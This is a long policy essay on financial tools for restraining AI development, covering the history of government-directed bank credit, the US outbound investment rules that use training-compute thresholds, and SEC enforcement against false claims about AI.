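The beneficiaries of pressure on banks have changed with each new administration since 2017. In January 2021, days before Trump left office, the OCC finalized a rule requiring large banks to give lawful businesses fair access to their services. It shelved the rule two weeks later, under President Biden. Pressure on banks over crypto came next, followed by the campaign against debanking.

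Banks also still act on hints of government policy before it becomes official. *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance* (Volkova, 2026) reports that in August 2026 seven agencies withdrew 2022 guidance that had encouraged special lending programs for underserved communities. *Banks ended aid to minority borrowers before official ban* (Place, 2026) reports that the Trump administration now forbids the programs, and that some banks had already closed theirs in anticipation. The administration did publish its guidance, so banks and their customers could read and challenge it, but some banks had given way before there was anything to challenge, much as they had with payday lenders.

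A future administration that feared AI could repeal the joint rule after another round of public comment and bring back reputation risk. AI safety advocates might welcome this if examiners used it to discourage loans for large training runs. The administration after that could use it to make banks drop a company that tests models for dangerous abilities, or a laboratory that refuses to remove safety limits from its products. *Vullo* would help an advocacy group punished for its opinions, but it might not protect the laboratory, because refusing to remove safety limits may not count as speech.

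## When central banks steered credit between industries

Between the 1940s and the 1980s, governments in many rich countries openly told banks which kinds of borrower to favor and which to turn away, whereas US examiners later only hinted that banks should turn away payday lenders. The governments' practice was called directed credit, and central banks usually carried it out. Because central banks have chosen between industries before, critics of mandate creep cannot call it unprecedented, but they can ask who told the central banks to do it.

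### How officials steered

The bluntest tool was a ceiling on how fast each bank's loans could grow, often with exemptions for uses the government liked, such as exports. A central bank could also charge banks a lower interest rate when they borrowed against loans to favored industries, which economists call a differentiated discount rate. Or officials could tell bankers what they wanted, knowing the bankers might need the central bank's help one day.

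Some rules limited the terms of loans. According to Time's *Government Credit Curb*, Americans who bought a car on credit from September 1950 had to pay a third of the price at once and the rest within 21 months. Some retailers had been offering goods with nothing down and three years to pay. Ignoring interest, the change would have taken the payments on a $2,000 car from about $56 a month to $667 down and about $63 a month.

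A special reserve requirement makes a lender place part of each new loan's value in an account that pays no interest. If *q* is that share and *i* the interest rate the lender pays for money, each dollar lent costs an extra

*q × i*

a year. With *q* at 15 percent and *i* at 16 percent, roughly the figures in the United States in March 1980, the extra cost is 2.4 percentage points. The increase in risk weights from 100 to 150 percent, discussed earlier for data-center loans, would add at most 0.42. But a special reserve requirement loses force when interest rates are low. If money costs 4 percent, the same 15 percent adds only 0.6 points.

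### Cars, houses and the war effort

President Franklin Roosevelt imposed the first American controls in August 1941, when he used a 1917 law, the Trading with the Enemy Act, to order the Fed to restrict credit for consumer goods. He explained in the order that making these goods took materials, skills and equipment needed for national defense. The Fed responded with Regulation W, which set minimum down payments and maximum repayment periods for all lenders, including shops that bank supervisors did not oversee.

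Consumer credit fell by half in two years. *Credit Controls*, Schreft's history published by the Richmond Fed, cautions that shortages of goods may have caused part of the fall. The Fed wanted to keep its power to control consumer credit after the war. Congress took the power away in 1947, then restored it for less than a year at Harry Truman's request. Congress restored it again in September 1950, during the Korean War, through the Defense Production Act. In January 1951, 400 economists signed a letter supporting such controls.

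The 1950 law also let the Fed set mortgage terms, which it did in Regulation X. The Fed explicitly targeted the industry's output. It wanted builders to start a third fewer homes in 1951 than in 1950, and they started about a quarter fewer. *The History of Cyclical Macroprudential Policy in the United States* (Elliott, Feldberg and Lehnert, 2013) notes that starts fell 40 percent for government-funded homes and less than 10 percent for others, and that many builders already had their permits when the rules arrived.

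The same history has the best statistical evidence on whether these controls moved credit. A year after the Fed tightened Regulation W, consumer credit was about 6 percent lower than it would otherwise have been. Total bank lending did not change, apparently because banks found other customers. An official who wanted to shrink one industry's borrowing without hurting the rest of the economy would hope for this result. But Elliott and colleagues call their results preliminary. When they pooled 245 American credit measures of all kinds, they could not distinguish the average effect from zero.

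### The lenders' committee of 1951

Regulations W and X governed households' borrowing. The government tried to restrain business loans through persuasion, using the Voluntary Credit Restraint Program. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act allowed competing companies to make agreements that antitrust law might otherwise forbid, and Truman delegated to the Fed the authority to organize such an agreement among lenders. Oliver Powell (1951), a Fed governor, explained that bankers and insurance executives had drafted the program and that it needed the Attorney General's approval, which it received on March 9, 1951.

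The Fed then asked lenders of every kind to judge a loan by its purpose as well as by the borrower's ability to repay. It asked them to refuse loans for speculation and for anything that did not help produce or distribute essential goods. A committee of four insurers, four investment banks and four commercial banks ran the program. In a speech that October, Powell (1951) called it "enlistment of the collective horse sense of all kinds of lenders" and a way to avoid clumsier government control. By December the committee had turned to businesses' capital expenditures, the nearest equivalent of spending on a data center. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York's *Bulletin No. 2 (Revised) of National Voluntary Credit Restraint Committee* (1951) concerns restrictions on financing for these expenditures.

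William McChesney Martin, the Fed's chair, defended his agency's program before Congress, saying the year's experience had proved selective measures effective and necessary (Martin 1951). A congressional subcommittee reviewed the evidence in 1952 and concluded that selective controls had allocated credit inefficiently. Bankers called them a step toward government planning, and other critics said they hurt poorer borrowers most. Congress had withdrawn the powers by 1953.

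### A law that covered every loan

Congress brought credit controls back in December 1969 without holding hearings. Supporters attached the Credit Control Act to a bill extending regulators' expiring authority to cap interest rates on deposits. The Act let the president authorize the Fed to control "any or all extensions of credit" if he found this necessary to fight inflation caused by too much lending. Opponents in the House warned of a "complete credit police state". Richard Nixon signed the bill to extend the authority over deposit rates, but called the credit provisions "unnecessary and undesirable".

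The case for the Act closely resembled today's complaint that the Fed needs two interest rates. A congressional committee had argued that businesses overinvesting in plant and equipment expected such high profits that only a very large rate increase would deter them, and that such an increase would devastate home building. A selective control would give the Fed another tool and spare home builders.

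The Act let the president authorize controls but not order the Fed to impose them. Jimmy Carter's Treasury Secretary reminded him in a 1979 memo that the Fed's board would "have to be persuaded". As an independent central bank, the Fed could therefore have refused.

### March 1980

By early 1980 prices were rising at an annual rate of 18 percent, and Edward Kennedy was challenging Carter for the Democratic nomination with a promise to freeze wages and prices. Carter had once called credit controls "inefficient, inequitable and costly to administer". Schreft concludes from White House memos that Carter's advisers now favored controls on consumers for political reasons. Paul Volcker, the Fed's chair, told a Senate committee on February 25 that he opposed using the Act, but he announced the controls less than three weeks later.

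On March 13, the Treasury Secretary asked whether the planned rules fell within the Act. *The President's Authority to Regulate Extensions of Credit* (1980), the official legal opinion written in response, concluded the same day that they did. Carter issued his order on March 14. The next day, the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas' *Circular No. 80-49* (1980) told bank chiefs in its district that the president had provided the authority for the new restraints.

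The Fed adopted six measures:

- Banks and finance companies were to keep the year's loan growth between 6 and 9 percent.
- Lenders had to deposit 15 percent of any growth in credit card balances and most unsecured personal loans.
- Money market funds had to deposit 15 percent of any growth in their assets.
- Large banks had to hold more reserves against money they raised in wholesale markets.
- Banks outside the Federal Reserve System had to make similar deposits.
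- Large banks that borrowed often from the Fed paid a surcharge of 3 percentage points.

The loan-growth limit was officially voluntary, but breaking the rules could bring a fine of $1,000 and a year in jail. Volcker told Congress that the Fed was giving banks "backboning" so that they could say no. The Fed asked banks to keep credit available to small businesses, farmers, home buyers and car buyers, and to refuse loans for takeovers and commodity speculation. It left each bank to work out the details.

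The Fed expected little to happen. The rule on consumer credit covered $184 billion of loans in an economy with about $4 trillion of credit. But consumer installment credit shrank at an annual rate of 8 percent in April and 13 percent in May, retail sales fell at the fastest rate in 29 years, and unemployment rose by 1.6 percentage points in two months. Kling's *Forgotten Macroeconomic History* quotes an interview in which Volcker remembered people cutting up their credit cards and mailing the pieces to the president as a patriotic duty.

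The Fed halved the deposit requirements in May and announced on July 3 that it would end the program. That December, Congress set the Credit Control Act to expire in June 1982. Supporters tried to revive it in 1982 and 1983 but failed both times. The Fed opposed the 1982 attempt.

### Controls or high interest rates

The recession had started in January, before the controls, so they did not cause it. The Fed had been tightening monetary policy since October 1979, and banks were already issuing fewer credit cards because state laws capped the interest they could charge. Home sales slipped in February, before Carter announced the controls. The controls also raised interest rates at first by making large banks' funding more expensive, so part of the apparent effect of high rates was due to the controls.

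Schreft's best evidence that the controls had a separate effect is the kind of spending that fell. Household consumption accounted for 79 percent of the shortfall in output in 1980, compared with about 35 percent in the average postwar recession. High interest rates usually hit construction and business investment hardest, so a slump led by consumer spending suggests that the controls were responsible. This is not proof, because high rates also affect households that borrow to buy cars and appliances. Using simulations at the time, the forecasting firm Data Resources estimated that the controls reduced output by $23 billion and did not lower inflation.

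The reason for the quick recovery is less clear. Spending rebounded as soon as the controls ended, but banks' prime lending rate had also fallen from 20 percent in April to 11 percent in July.

Volcker later said that the deposit requirement on card balances could not have affected anyone for months, since balances were far below their Christmas peak. He seems to have misremembered the rule slightly, because the Fed first measured growth from March 14 and offered a seasonal adjustment only in April. But he was right that the announcement had more effect than the requirement itself. Home and car loans fell even though they were exempt, and Frederick Schultz, the Fed's vice chair, admitted that lending shrank in "even those sectors that were explicitly exempted from the controls".

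Credit controls on AI could likewise have much larger or smaller effects than officials intend. If an official announced a modest charge on loans for frontier training, lenders might also stop financing hospitals' servers, or the share prices of every chip company might fall at once. It is just as possible that the charge would have too little effect, since a handful of technology companies with their own cash would be much harder to frighten than millions of households.

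### Britain, Japan and France

In Britain, the Bank of England steered credit mostly by making requests to banks. In 1965, for example, it asked them to limit the growth of their lending to 5 percent over the year and to give exporters priority. A 1946 Act had brought the Bank into public ownership and let the Treasury give it directions. The Bank could make recommendations to bankers and, with the Treasury's authorization, issue orders, but it never needed to issue one.

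From 1973 the Bank also had the "corset", which limited the growth of banks' interest-bearing deposits. A bank whose deposits grew too fast had to place a share of the excess at the Bank of England without interest, and that share rose with the size of the excess. The corset restrained total lending but did not distinguish between industries, so officials still relied on guidance to steer credit between them. Ministers openly acknowledged their part in the scheme. In 1976 Denis Healey, then Chancellor, told Parliament that the Bank was reactivating it "with my approval" (Hansard (1976)). Two years later a Treasury minister told MPs that he reserved the right to do so again (Hansard (1978)).

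The Bank of Japan gave each large bank a quarterly limit on new lending, a practice known as window guidance. No statute required banks to comply, but they depended on the central bank for cheap loans. The Bank of Japan ended the practice in 1991. Until 1998, a wartime law let the finance ministry give the central bank orders.

France went furthest in steering credit. After nationalizing its central bank in 1945, it set up a National Credit Council chaired by the finance minister. The Banque de France capped lending in several periods and made it easier for banks to obtain cash against investment loans that the state wanted to encourage. Eric Monnet, who wrote with van 't Klooster that mandates are never narrow, is the leading historian of this system. In a 2014 article, he found that French credit limits had large and lasting effects on production and prices between 1948 and 1973, while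 changes in the central bank's interest rate explained little. His result shows that limiting the amount of credit can work without high interest rates, but it concerns the whole economy, so it does not show that officials picked the right industries.

### Where the money went instead

When central banks restricted a type of lending, it often moved elsewhere. In 1929 the Fed pressed banks to stop lending to stockbrokers. Banks lent less, but interest rates of 9 or 10 percent attracted so much money from corporations and other nonbanks that total lending to brokers rose.

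In 1980, American banks could avoid the reserve requirement on wholesale funding by moving a customer's loan to a foreign affiliate. Money market funds that had reached their limit opened "clone" funds with nearly the same investments. The funds' assets grew by more than 30 percent between mid-March and late July.

The Bank of England's *The supplementary special deposits scheme* (1982) concludes that the corset contained wholesale deposits but tended to push banking business into other channels. Companies borrowed by selling bank-guaranteed short-term bills, which did not count as deposits. After Britain abolished exchange controls in 1979, they could also borrow sterling abroad. When the corset ended in June 1980, much of this business returned to the banks, and the main measure of the money supply rose about 5 percent in a month.

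Japan has the clearest example of loans reaching an industry through lenders that a rule did not restrict. In March 1990 the finance ministry told banks not to let their property lending grow faster than their total lending. The rule did not stop agricultural cooperatives from lending to specialized housing-finance companies, which went on lending to developers. When those companies collapsed, taxpayers had to contribute ¥685 billion.

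Governments gave up the controls partly because borrowers could get around them. Once money could cross borders freely, limiting domestic banks' lending mainly helped foreign banks. Governments also came to believe that competing banks would allocate credit better than officials could. Britain, France and Japan all dropped their main lending controls years before they made their central banks independent, so independence did not end the controls.

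### What China still does

China never stopped steering credit between industries. By law the People's Bank of China makes monetary policy under the leadership of the State Council, the country's cabinet, so following industrial policy is within its mandate. At the end of 2020 the central bank and the banking regulator limited property loans to 40 percent of lending at the largest banks. The central bank also refinances loans for approved purposes on favorable terms. In May 2025 it raised the quota for technology and equipment loans to 800 billion yuan, about $110 billion.

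The property limit shows that a government can still restrain one industry's borrowing if it controls the largest banks. But technology is on China's list of favored industries, so an American rule that reduced AI lending would coincide with a Chinese rule designed to increase it.

### What the precedent supports

Elliott (2014) finds the American record encouraging because politicians sometimes support tighter credit and the measures can affect the supply of credit as intended. The Fed can also treat one industry differently from another, as it did when it administered a target for house building.

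But the precedent is much weaker for a central bank that acts alone. A president or Congress authorized the controls of 1941, 1948, 1950 and 1980. Before March 1951, the Fed was not free to set interest rates because it had to keep the government's borrowing costs low. Credit controls partly substituted for the rate increases it could not make.

There are exceptions. In 1955, after Congress had taken away the Fed's power over mortgages, the New York Fed cautioned banks against financing mortgage lenders. In September 1966 the Fed sent banks a letter asking them to slow their loans to businesses, which were growing at 20 percent a year, and said that banks that refused might find it harder to borrow from the Fed. No president had ordered the request, and the Fed was independent by then. It withdrew the request in December as the economy slowed. A supporter of restraint on AI could fairly cite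 1966 as a case of the Fed steering credit away from business investment, while a critic could cite it as the kind of unaccountable pressure that later rules on debanking were meant to end.

Officials used these programs to lower inflation, strengthen the currency or secure more steel for the army, and none of the programs restricted a product because it was dangerous. Regulation W reduced car sales, but officials would have welcomed those sales if materials had been plentiful. AI safety would therefore be a new goal for credit controls, even by the standards of the 1940s.

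### The powers that remain

If the Credit Control Act were still law, it would be fairly well suited to restraining the AI boom. The president would have to make a finding about inflation, and could cite more than $680 billion of new computing debt in 2026 and Fed officials who blame data centers for higher prices. The Fed could then limit loans from private credit funds as well as banks, which no current rule on bank capital can do. The controls would still not reach companies that build from their own profits. A president who made the finding because he feared AI would also invite accusations that inflation was a pretext.

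The Act is no longer in force, and Congress has not replaced it. The remaining powers are either very broad and reserved for emergencies, or aimed at something other than loans to an industry.

| Surviving power | Who can use it | What it could reach |
|---|---|---|
| Trading with the Enemy Act (1917) | The president, in wartime | Transfers of credit through any bank |
| Emergency Banking Act (1933) | The Treasury Secretary, with the president's approval, in a proclaimed emergency | All business of banks in the Federal Reserve System |
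| Federal Reserve Act, rules on lending to banks | The regional Federal Reserve Banks | Central bank loans to banks that lend unsoundly |
| Securities Exchange Act (1934) | The Fed | Borrowing to buy shares |
| Defense Production Act, section 708 | The president or an official he chooses | Voluntary agreements among companies |

*Draft Report on Mandatory Control of Credit* (Clark, 1951) quotes President Truman asking his advisers whether they could use the Emergency Banking Act to curtail bank lending. Read literally, the Act would let the Treasury forbid banks to finance AI. But Congress passed it during a banking panic to protect depositors, and a court that refused to read a power to impose tariffs into a power to regulate imports would be unlikely to read a power to set technology policy into this Act.

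The Federal Reserve Act requires each Reserve Bank to watch for lending that is "inconsistent with the maintenance of sound credit conditions" and to consider this before it lends to a bank. That language could cover data-center loans that are unlikely to be repaid, but not a sound loan to an AI laboratory whose work is dangerous. The provision also gives the Fed little leverage over healthy banks, which seldom need to borrow from it.

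The power over borrowing to buy shares is the most selective of the five, since the Fed may set stricter limits for particular securities. The Fed changed the general limit 23 times between 1934 and 1974 and has left it at 50 percent ever since. Elliott and colleagues find that tighter limits probably reduced such borrowing, but they have no good evidence that the limits restrained share prices. The Fed could use the power to limit the leverage that worries Barr. But hedge funds can get the same exposure through derivatives, and the effect on chip purchases would be indirect.

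Section 708 of the Defense Production Act is permanent, but Congress has to keep renewing most of the rest. Congress ended the Act's use for voluntary credit programs in 1952, and the section has changed since then. To revive the lenders' committee, a president would first have to find that conditions may directly threaten the national defense. Lenders could still decline to join, and many would in the case of AI, because the loans are profitable and the government wants the data centers. The Act's power to allocate scarce materials, when in force, looks more useful for slowing AI because it could in principle apply to chips.

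In peacetime, presidents now rely on the 1977 emergency law at issue in the tariff case. It covers transfers of credit only where a foreign country or one of its nationals has an interest, so it would not normally apply to a loan from an American fund to an American laboratory.

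## Outbound investment rules as a financial restriction on AI authorized by law

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 covers American investment in foreign AI companies. President Joe Biden used it in August 2023 to restrict investment in Chinese technology, and a little over two years later Congress wrote the restrictions into a statute. That statute is probably the closest US law comes to slowing AI through financial regulation, because it names AI and limits who may finance it.

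### From an emergency order to a statute

Bills to screen American investment abroad had failed in Congress before Biden acted. According to Gibson Dunn's *Much Ado About Outbound* (2024), that failure built support for executive action. Opponents thought sanctions and export controls could already deal with the risks, while supporters wanted to counter Chinese policies that press American companies to hand over technology (Congressional Research Service, 2024). In July 2023 the Senate voted 91–6 to make investors report certain technology deals, but negotiators later dropped the provision from that year's defense law.

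Biden's order of August 9, 2023 named China, including Hong Kong and Macau, as a country of concern and covered semiconductors, quantum technology and AI. According to the U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), the order partly concerned the intangible benefits that often accompany American investment. A start-up backed by a well-known venture fund gets advice, contacts and prestige as well as money.

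The detailed rule, the U.S. Treasury's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024), took effect on January 2, 2025. It relied on a declared national emergency, which lapses after a year unless the president renews it. Trump renewed this one in August 2026 in the Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency* (2026).

On December 18, 2025, Trump signed the defense law for fiscal 2026, which contained the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act (COINS Act). The act added a new title to the Defense Production Act, the law that had authorized credit controls in 1950. HSF Kramer's *Codifying the Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026) notes that the COINS Act did not immediately change Treasury's rules but gave Treasury's outbound investment program express statutory authorization. That matters in court,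 where judges look for clear authorization. Covington's *FY26 NDAA Outbound Investment Provisions Overview* (2025) describes a bipartisan consensus, reached after several years of deliberation, that the restrictions should not depend on executive action alone.

### Which investors and deals the rule covers

The rule applies to "U.S. persons." According to Dechert's *The Outbound Investment Net Widens* (2026), these are American citizens and permanent residents anywhere in the world, companies organized under US law and their foreign branches, and anyone in the United States. U.S. persons must also take all reasonable steps to stop foreign companies they control from making prohibited deals.

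The rule covers deals that give the investor a share of a Chinese company that does certain work in one of the three fields. Akin's *Treasury Proposes To Significantly Expand Prohibitions On US Outbound Investment* (2026) lists purchases of shares, rights to acquire shares later, loans that convert into shares or give the lender similar rights, and new ventures in China. The rule does not cover ordinary bank loans.

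Most passive investments are also exempt. Americans may buy publicly traded shares and registered funds that hold them. They may also put up to $2 million into a foreign investment fund as a limited partner, or more if the fund contractually agrees not to use their money for prohibited deals. An investor generally loses these exceptions by obtaining a board seat or other rights beyond the usual protections for minority shareholders. This distinction fits the order's focus on advice and contacts, but it also means the rule was not designed to cut off all money to Chinese companies.

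Investors must find out what the company does and decide for themselves whether a deal is prohibited, notifiable or outside the program, rather than apply to Treasury for a license for each deal. A notifiable deal can go ahead, but the investor must report it to Treasury within 30 days of closing.

### Computing thresholds and intended uses

The rule defines an AI system very broadly, as any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for human purposes, and any software or hardware that operates using one (reproduced in CustomsMobile, 2024). Two tests then narrow the range of AI developers affected, one based on the number of computing operations used to train the system and the other on the system's purpose. Meeting either test is enough to put a deal in a tier.

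| Tier | Training computation | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | More than 10²⁵ operations, or 10²⁴ if the data are mainly biological sequences | Exclusively designed or intended for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use |
| Notifiable | More than 10²³ operations | Designed partly for those uses, or intended for cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing or control of robots |
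| Outside the program | 10²³ operations or fewer | Anything else |

Suppose an American venture fund wants to pay $10 million for a stake in a Shanghai start-up that makes chatbots for online shops. The number of operations needed to train a language model is roughly

*C = 6 × N × D*,

where *N* is the number of parameters, the adjustable values in the model, and *D* is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. If the start-up has trained a model with 1 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens, *C* is 6 × 10²¹ and the fund can invest without telling anyone. With 30 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, *C* is 3.6 × 10²³, so the fund must notify Treasury. With 300 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, *C* is 1.8 × 10²⁵ and the investment is illegal, although the start-up still only makes chatbots for shops.

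The purpose test can give the opposite result. If the start-up adapted its smallest model for mass surveillance by the police, the investment would be illegal at 6 × 10²¹ operations. In both cases, legality depends on the situation when the fund invests. A fund that bought its stake early would not have to sell when the start-up trained the largest model, but it could not buy more shares.

For a deal worth *T*, the maximum civil penalty is

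*max($250,000, 2T)*,

with the $250,000 adjusted for inflation. The fund in the example would risk $20 million, and Treasury could make it sell the stake. Small investors have to be careful too. National Law Review's *Revised Outbound Investment Rule Extends Coverage to Biotech and 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that Treasury announced its first penalty on October 7, 2026. It fined Amidi, the parent company of the start-up accelerator Plug and Play, $200,000 because a Chinese fund it controls had put just over $90,000 into a Shanghai robotics company without notifying Treasury. The investment itself was allowed.

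### Treasury's plan to drop the thresholds

On October 22, 2026, Treasury proposed a rule that would remove both tests for AI. Covered investments in a Chinese company that develops any AI system would be illegal, whatever the system's size or purpose. The proposal uses the term "super intelligence," as a September 2026 executive order requires, but the ban would also cover systems far less advanced than frontier models. Steptoe's *Treasury Proposes Expanded Outbound Investment Restrictions Under The COINS Act* (2026) explains that a company could count as a developer just for building a product that extends someone else's model. Under the current rule, the company would have to modify the model substantially.

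Holland & Knight's *No Quantum Of Solace* (2026) quotes Treasury's argument that "no single measure, benchmark, or threshold is currently sufficient to distinguish advanced models." For example, V3, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, competed with leading American models. DeepSeek reported training it on 14.8 trillion tokens, and the model uses about 37 billion parameters for each token. By the formula above, that is 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold for a ban. On the computing test alone, the current rule would have let an American fund invest in DeepSeek as long as the fund reported the deal.

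Companies can also move out of China. According to Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026), Treasury struggled to justify reviewing the American firm Benchmark's investment in Manus, a Chinese AI start-up that had relocated to Singapore. The proposal would therefore also cover companies that do their main business in China but are headquartered elsewhere.

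The COINS Act expressly authorizes Treasury to define the technical limits of both tiers, as Latham & Watkins points out. Congress did not require a flat ban, and National Law Review's *US Treasury's COINS Act Proposal Would Broaden AI Investment Prohibitions* (2026) predicts that Treasury's choice will draw substantial comment. An investor might argue in court that Congress, by including a notifiable tier for AI, meant some AI investments to remain legal. Treasury could reply that Congress left the limits to its judgment. Comments are due by December 7, 2026, and the Act calls for a final rule by March 13, 2027. The computing thresholds still apply until a new rule takes effect.

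### Whether the rule reduced investment

American investors were once important to Chinese AI. Emily Weinstein and Ngor Luong of Georgetown University counted 401 deals with American participation between 2015 and 2021. Those deals raised $40.2 billion, or 37 percent of all investment in Chinese AI companies in that period, though the figure includes money from co-investors in other countries.

Much of the decline came before the restrictions. According to the data company PitchBook, American venture investment in China fell from $32.9 billion in 2021 to $9.7 billion in 2022, the year before Biden's order. China's crackdown on its own technology companies had made such investments less attractive, and the country's economy was slowing. In June 2023 the venture firm Sequoia announced that it would split off its Chinese business. But some investors may have left because they expected restrictions,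 which Congress had been debating since 2021.

There is little evidence from after January 2025. Treasury received about 100 notifications in the first 21 months, or roughly five a month. These cover only legal deals that investors reported, so they don't measure how many deals the ban prevented or how many investors dropped deals to avoid the paperwork. In *US Treasury’s ‘Reverse CFIUS’ Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026), Skadden did not expect the COINS Act's changes to have a major impact on investment flows, but it wrote this nine months before Treasury proposed the flat ban.

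Even a large fall in American investment might not slow Chinese AI much. DeepSeek's funding came from its founder's hedge fund, so Treasury had no American investor to stop. European and other foreign investors can also replace Americans. Rhodium Group expects the United States to press its trading partners to adopt similar controls.

### How far the precedent applies at home

The outbound investment program counters one objection to financial restraints on AI by showing that a US law can single out AI and that officials can write a computing threshold into a financial rule that investors can follow. Courts do not appear to have reviewed the program, but a challenger would struggle to argue that Congress never gave Treasury power over investment in AI.

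Its purpose, however, is almost the opposite of slowing AI in general. Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, defended limits on a rival's capabilities, saying in KSAT's *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (2026) that capital can speed up military capabilities "just as surely as technology transfer can." If the venture fund in the example cannot invest its $10 million in Shanghai, it may invest the money in a San Francisco laboratory, which the program does not restrict. The restrictions could therefore speed up American AI slightly.

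The program is also a weak precedent for an independent regulator that wants to act alone. Treasury runs it under a secretary whom the president can dismiss at any time. Biden acted before Congress had passed a specific law, but he was an elected president using a power over foreign transactions, and Congress later endorsed the program. A central bank that restricted domestic loans would be unelected and could not rely on that power.

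### What Congress would have to write

A domestic version would need new answers to most of the questions that the COINS Act settles.

| Element | Outbound program | Domestic equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Protect national security against foreign rivals | Reduce severe harm to the public from AI, whoever builds it |
| Developers covered | Companies tied to China and a few other countries | Any developer above a threshold, counting affiliates together |
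| Money covered | Mainly shares and similar rights | Also loans, bonds, leases, guarantees and suppliers' investments |
| Threshold | Set by Treasury after public comment | Set by Congress, with a technical agency allowed to adjust it |
| Restrictions | Notification or prohibition | Notification, then no new funding until the developer meets safety conditions |
| Enforcement | Treasury | Treasury or bank regulators, relying on the technical agency's findings |

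The threshold would soon be out of date if Congress fixed it permanently. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for language models to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match the performance of a 10²⁵-operation model two years later with about 1.25 × 10²⁴ operations. Congress would have to give an agency clear permission to lower the threshold.

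A measure of what a model can do might stay useful for longer. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* proposes that developers compare models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token in unseen text, with lower scores being better. On OpenAI's test, the logarithm of perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and has since dropped below 0.8. A better training method would lower perplexity even if the developer used no more computation. But a lender would need the score before the model existed, so the law would have to rely on a forecast, probably the developer's own. An agency would also have to keep the test text secret, or developers could train on it.

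A law to slow AI would have to cover more kinds of financing than the COINS Act does. Treasury's proposal, for example, exempts bank lending. Congress could include loans and leases, and override state fair-access laws. If Congress also restricted what developers spend from their own profits, it would be regulating training directly, and lenders would only help with enforcement.

No bill in Congress appears to restrict domestic AI finance for the sake of safety. The closest proposals would regulate AI models or data center construction. In December 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders called for a moratorium on new data centers, which would stop construction regardless of who paid for it. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers to put models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations through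 an Energy Department testing program before release. The bill places no duty on investors or lenders. A financing rule could add an earlier check, because developers usually need the money before they start training, whereas the bill would block only a model's release.

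## Disclosure rules and enforcement against false AI claims

The SEC needs no new law to act against a frontier AI company that lies about its technology or hides a serious problem. Since the 1930s, US law has required companies that sell shares to the public to describe their business and its risks truthfully, so that investors can decide what the shares are worth. The SEC can enforce this requirement without deciding how fast AI should advance.

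For the same reason, the SEC may not reject an offering because it thinks the product is dangerous or the shares are a bad buy. Some US states used to make such judgments, and in 1980 Massachusetts barred its residents from buying into Apple's first share offering because regulators thought the shares too risky. In 1996 Congress took this power from the states for shares listed on the main exchanges. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares, carries the standard notice that the SEC has neither approved nor disapproved of the shares, and claiming otherwise is a crime.

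### From a false claim to a penalty

AI-washing means making false or exaggerated claims to investors about a firm's use of AI. The SEC brought two AI-washing cases in March 2024. One was against Delphia, an investment adviser that had said for several years that it fed its clients' personal data into a machine-learning system that helped pick investments. When SEC examiners asked in 2021, Delphia admitted that it had never used the data that way, but it kept making similar claims in its advertising. The Investment Advisers Act forbids advisers to mislead clients even through carelessness, so the SEC did not have to show that Delphia meant to deceive anyone. Delphia paid $225,000.

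The other adviser, Global Predictions, had called itself the first regulated AI financial adviser and could not produce documents to support this. It paid $175,000. Gesmer Updegrove's *SEC Warns AI Companies Over Misleading Disclosures* (2026) calls both cases relatively straightforward because the advisers' claims did not match what they did.

Later cases follow the same pattern.

| Company | Claim | Evidence against it | Legal basis | Result |
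|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presto, January 2025 | Its own AI took drive-through orders without human help | It first used another firm's technology; with its own, people helped with most orders | Antifraud and public-company reporting rules | Order to stop; no fine |
| Nate, April 2025 | Its app used AI to complete online purchases | Workers abroad allegedly entered the orders by hand | Securities fraud; wire fraud in the criminal case | SEC lawsuit and Justice Department charges against the founder |
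| GenesisAI, August 2026 | Customers were waiting to use its marketplace for AI models | The waitlist allegedly did not exist | Antifraud rules | Court order; former chief executive to give up $50,000 plus interest and pay a $50,000 penalty |
| Cryptoaiml, September 2026 | Its AI trading signals were 98 percent accurate | It allegedly made no trades | Antifraud rules | Pending when announced |
| TSAI Pro, September 2026 | Investors could rent AI bots that guaranteed profits | The bots allegedly did not exist | Antifraud rules | Pending when announced |

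Nate raised more than $42 million, and its founder told investors that the app worked almost entirely by itself. Prosecutors put the true automation rate at effectively zero. The 2026 cases are smaller. The SEC brought no cases focused on AI claims in the first half of 2026, according to Legal 500's *Three New SEC Cases Show Continued Scrutiny Of AI-washing Claims* (2026). In September it accused Cryptoaiml of taking $12.5 million from more than 300 people (Romero, *Fake signals, frozen accounts*, 2026). Claims Journal's *Fake WhatsApp-Fueled Trades Bilked Investors, SEC Says* (2026) puts losses from the fake AI trading schemes at more than $15 million.

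All seven cases concerned what the technology could do, whether the company used it at all, or how much demand there was for it. None concerned a claim that an AI system was safe. Private lawsuits have a similar focus. The American Bar Association's *AI Washing* (2026) reports that AI-related shareholder class actions more than doubled from 2023 to 2024. For example, shareholders of the medical company Tempus allege that it overstated its AI capabilities and the value of its contracts. Legal 500 reports that such suits kept increasing in 2026, and that lawyers still focused on risk disclosures, revenue, customer demand, disappointing results and technical abilities.

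Shareholders have sued over safety claims at least once, accusing Tesla of exaggerating how safe and effective its self-driving software was. A federal judge dismissed the case in 2024. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) mentions a different kind of lawsuit, which alleges that Anthropic and other developers knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. Its plaintiffs are advocacy groups, not investors seeking compensation for a fall in the share price.

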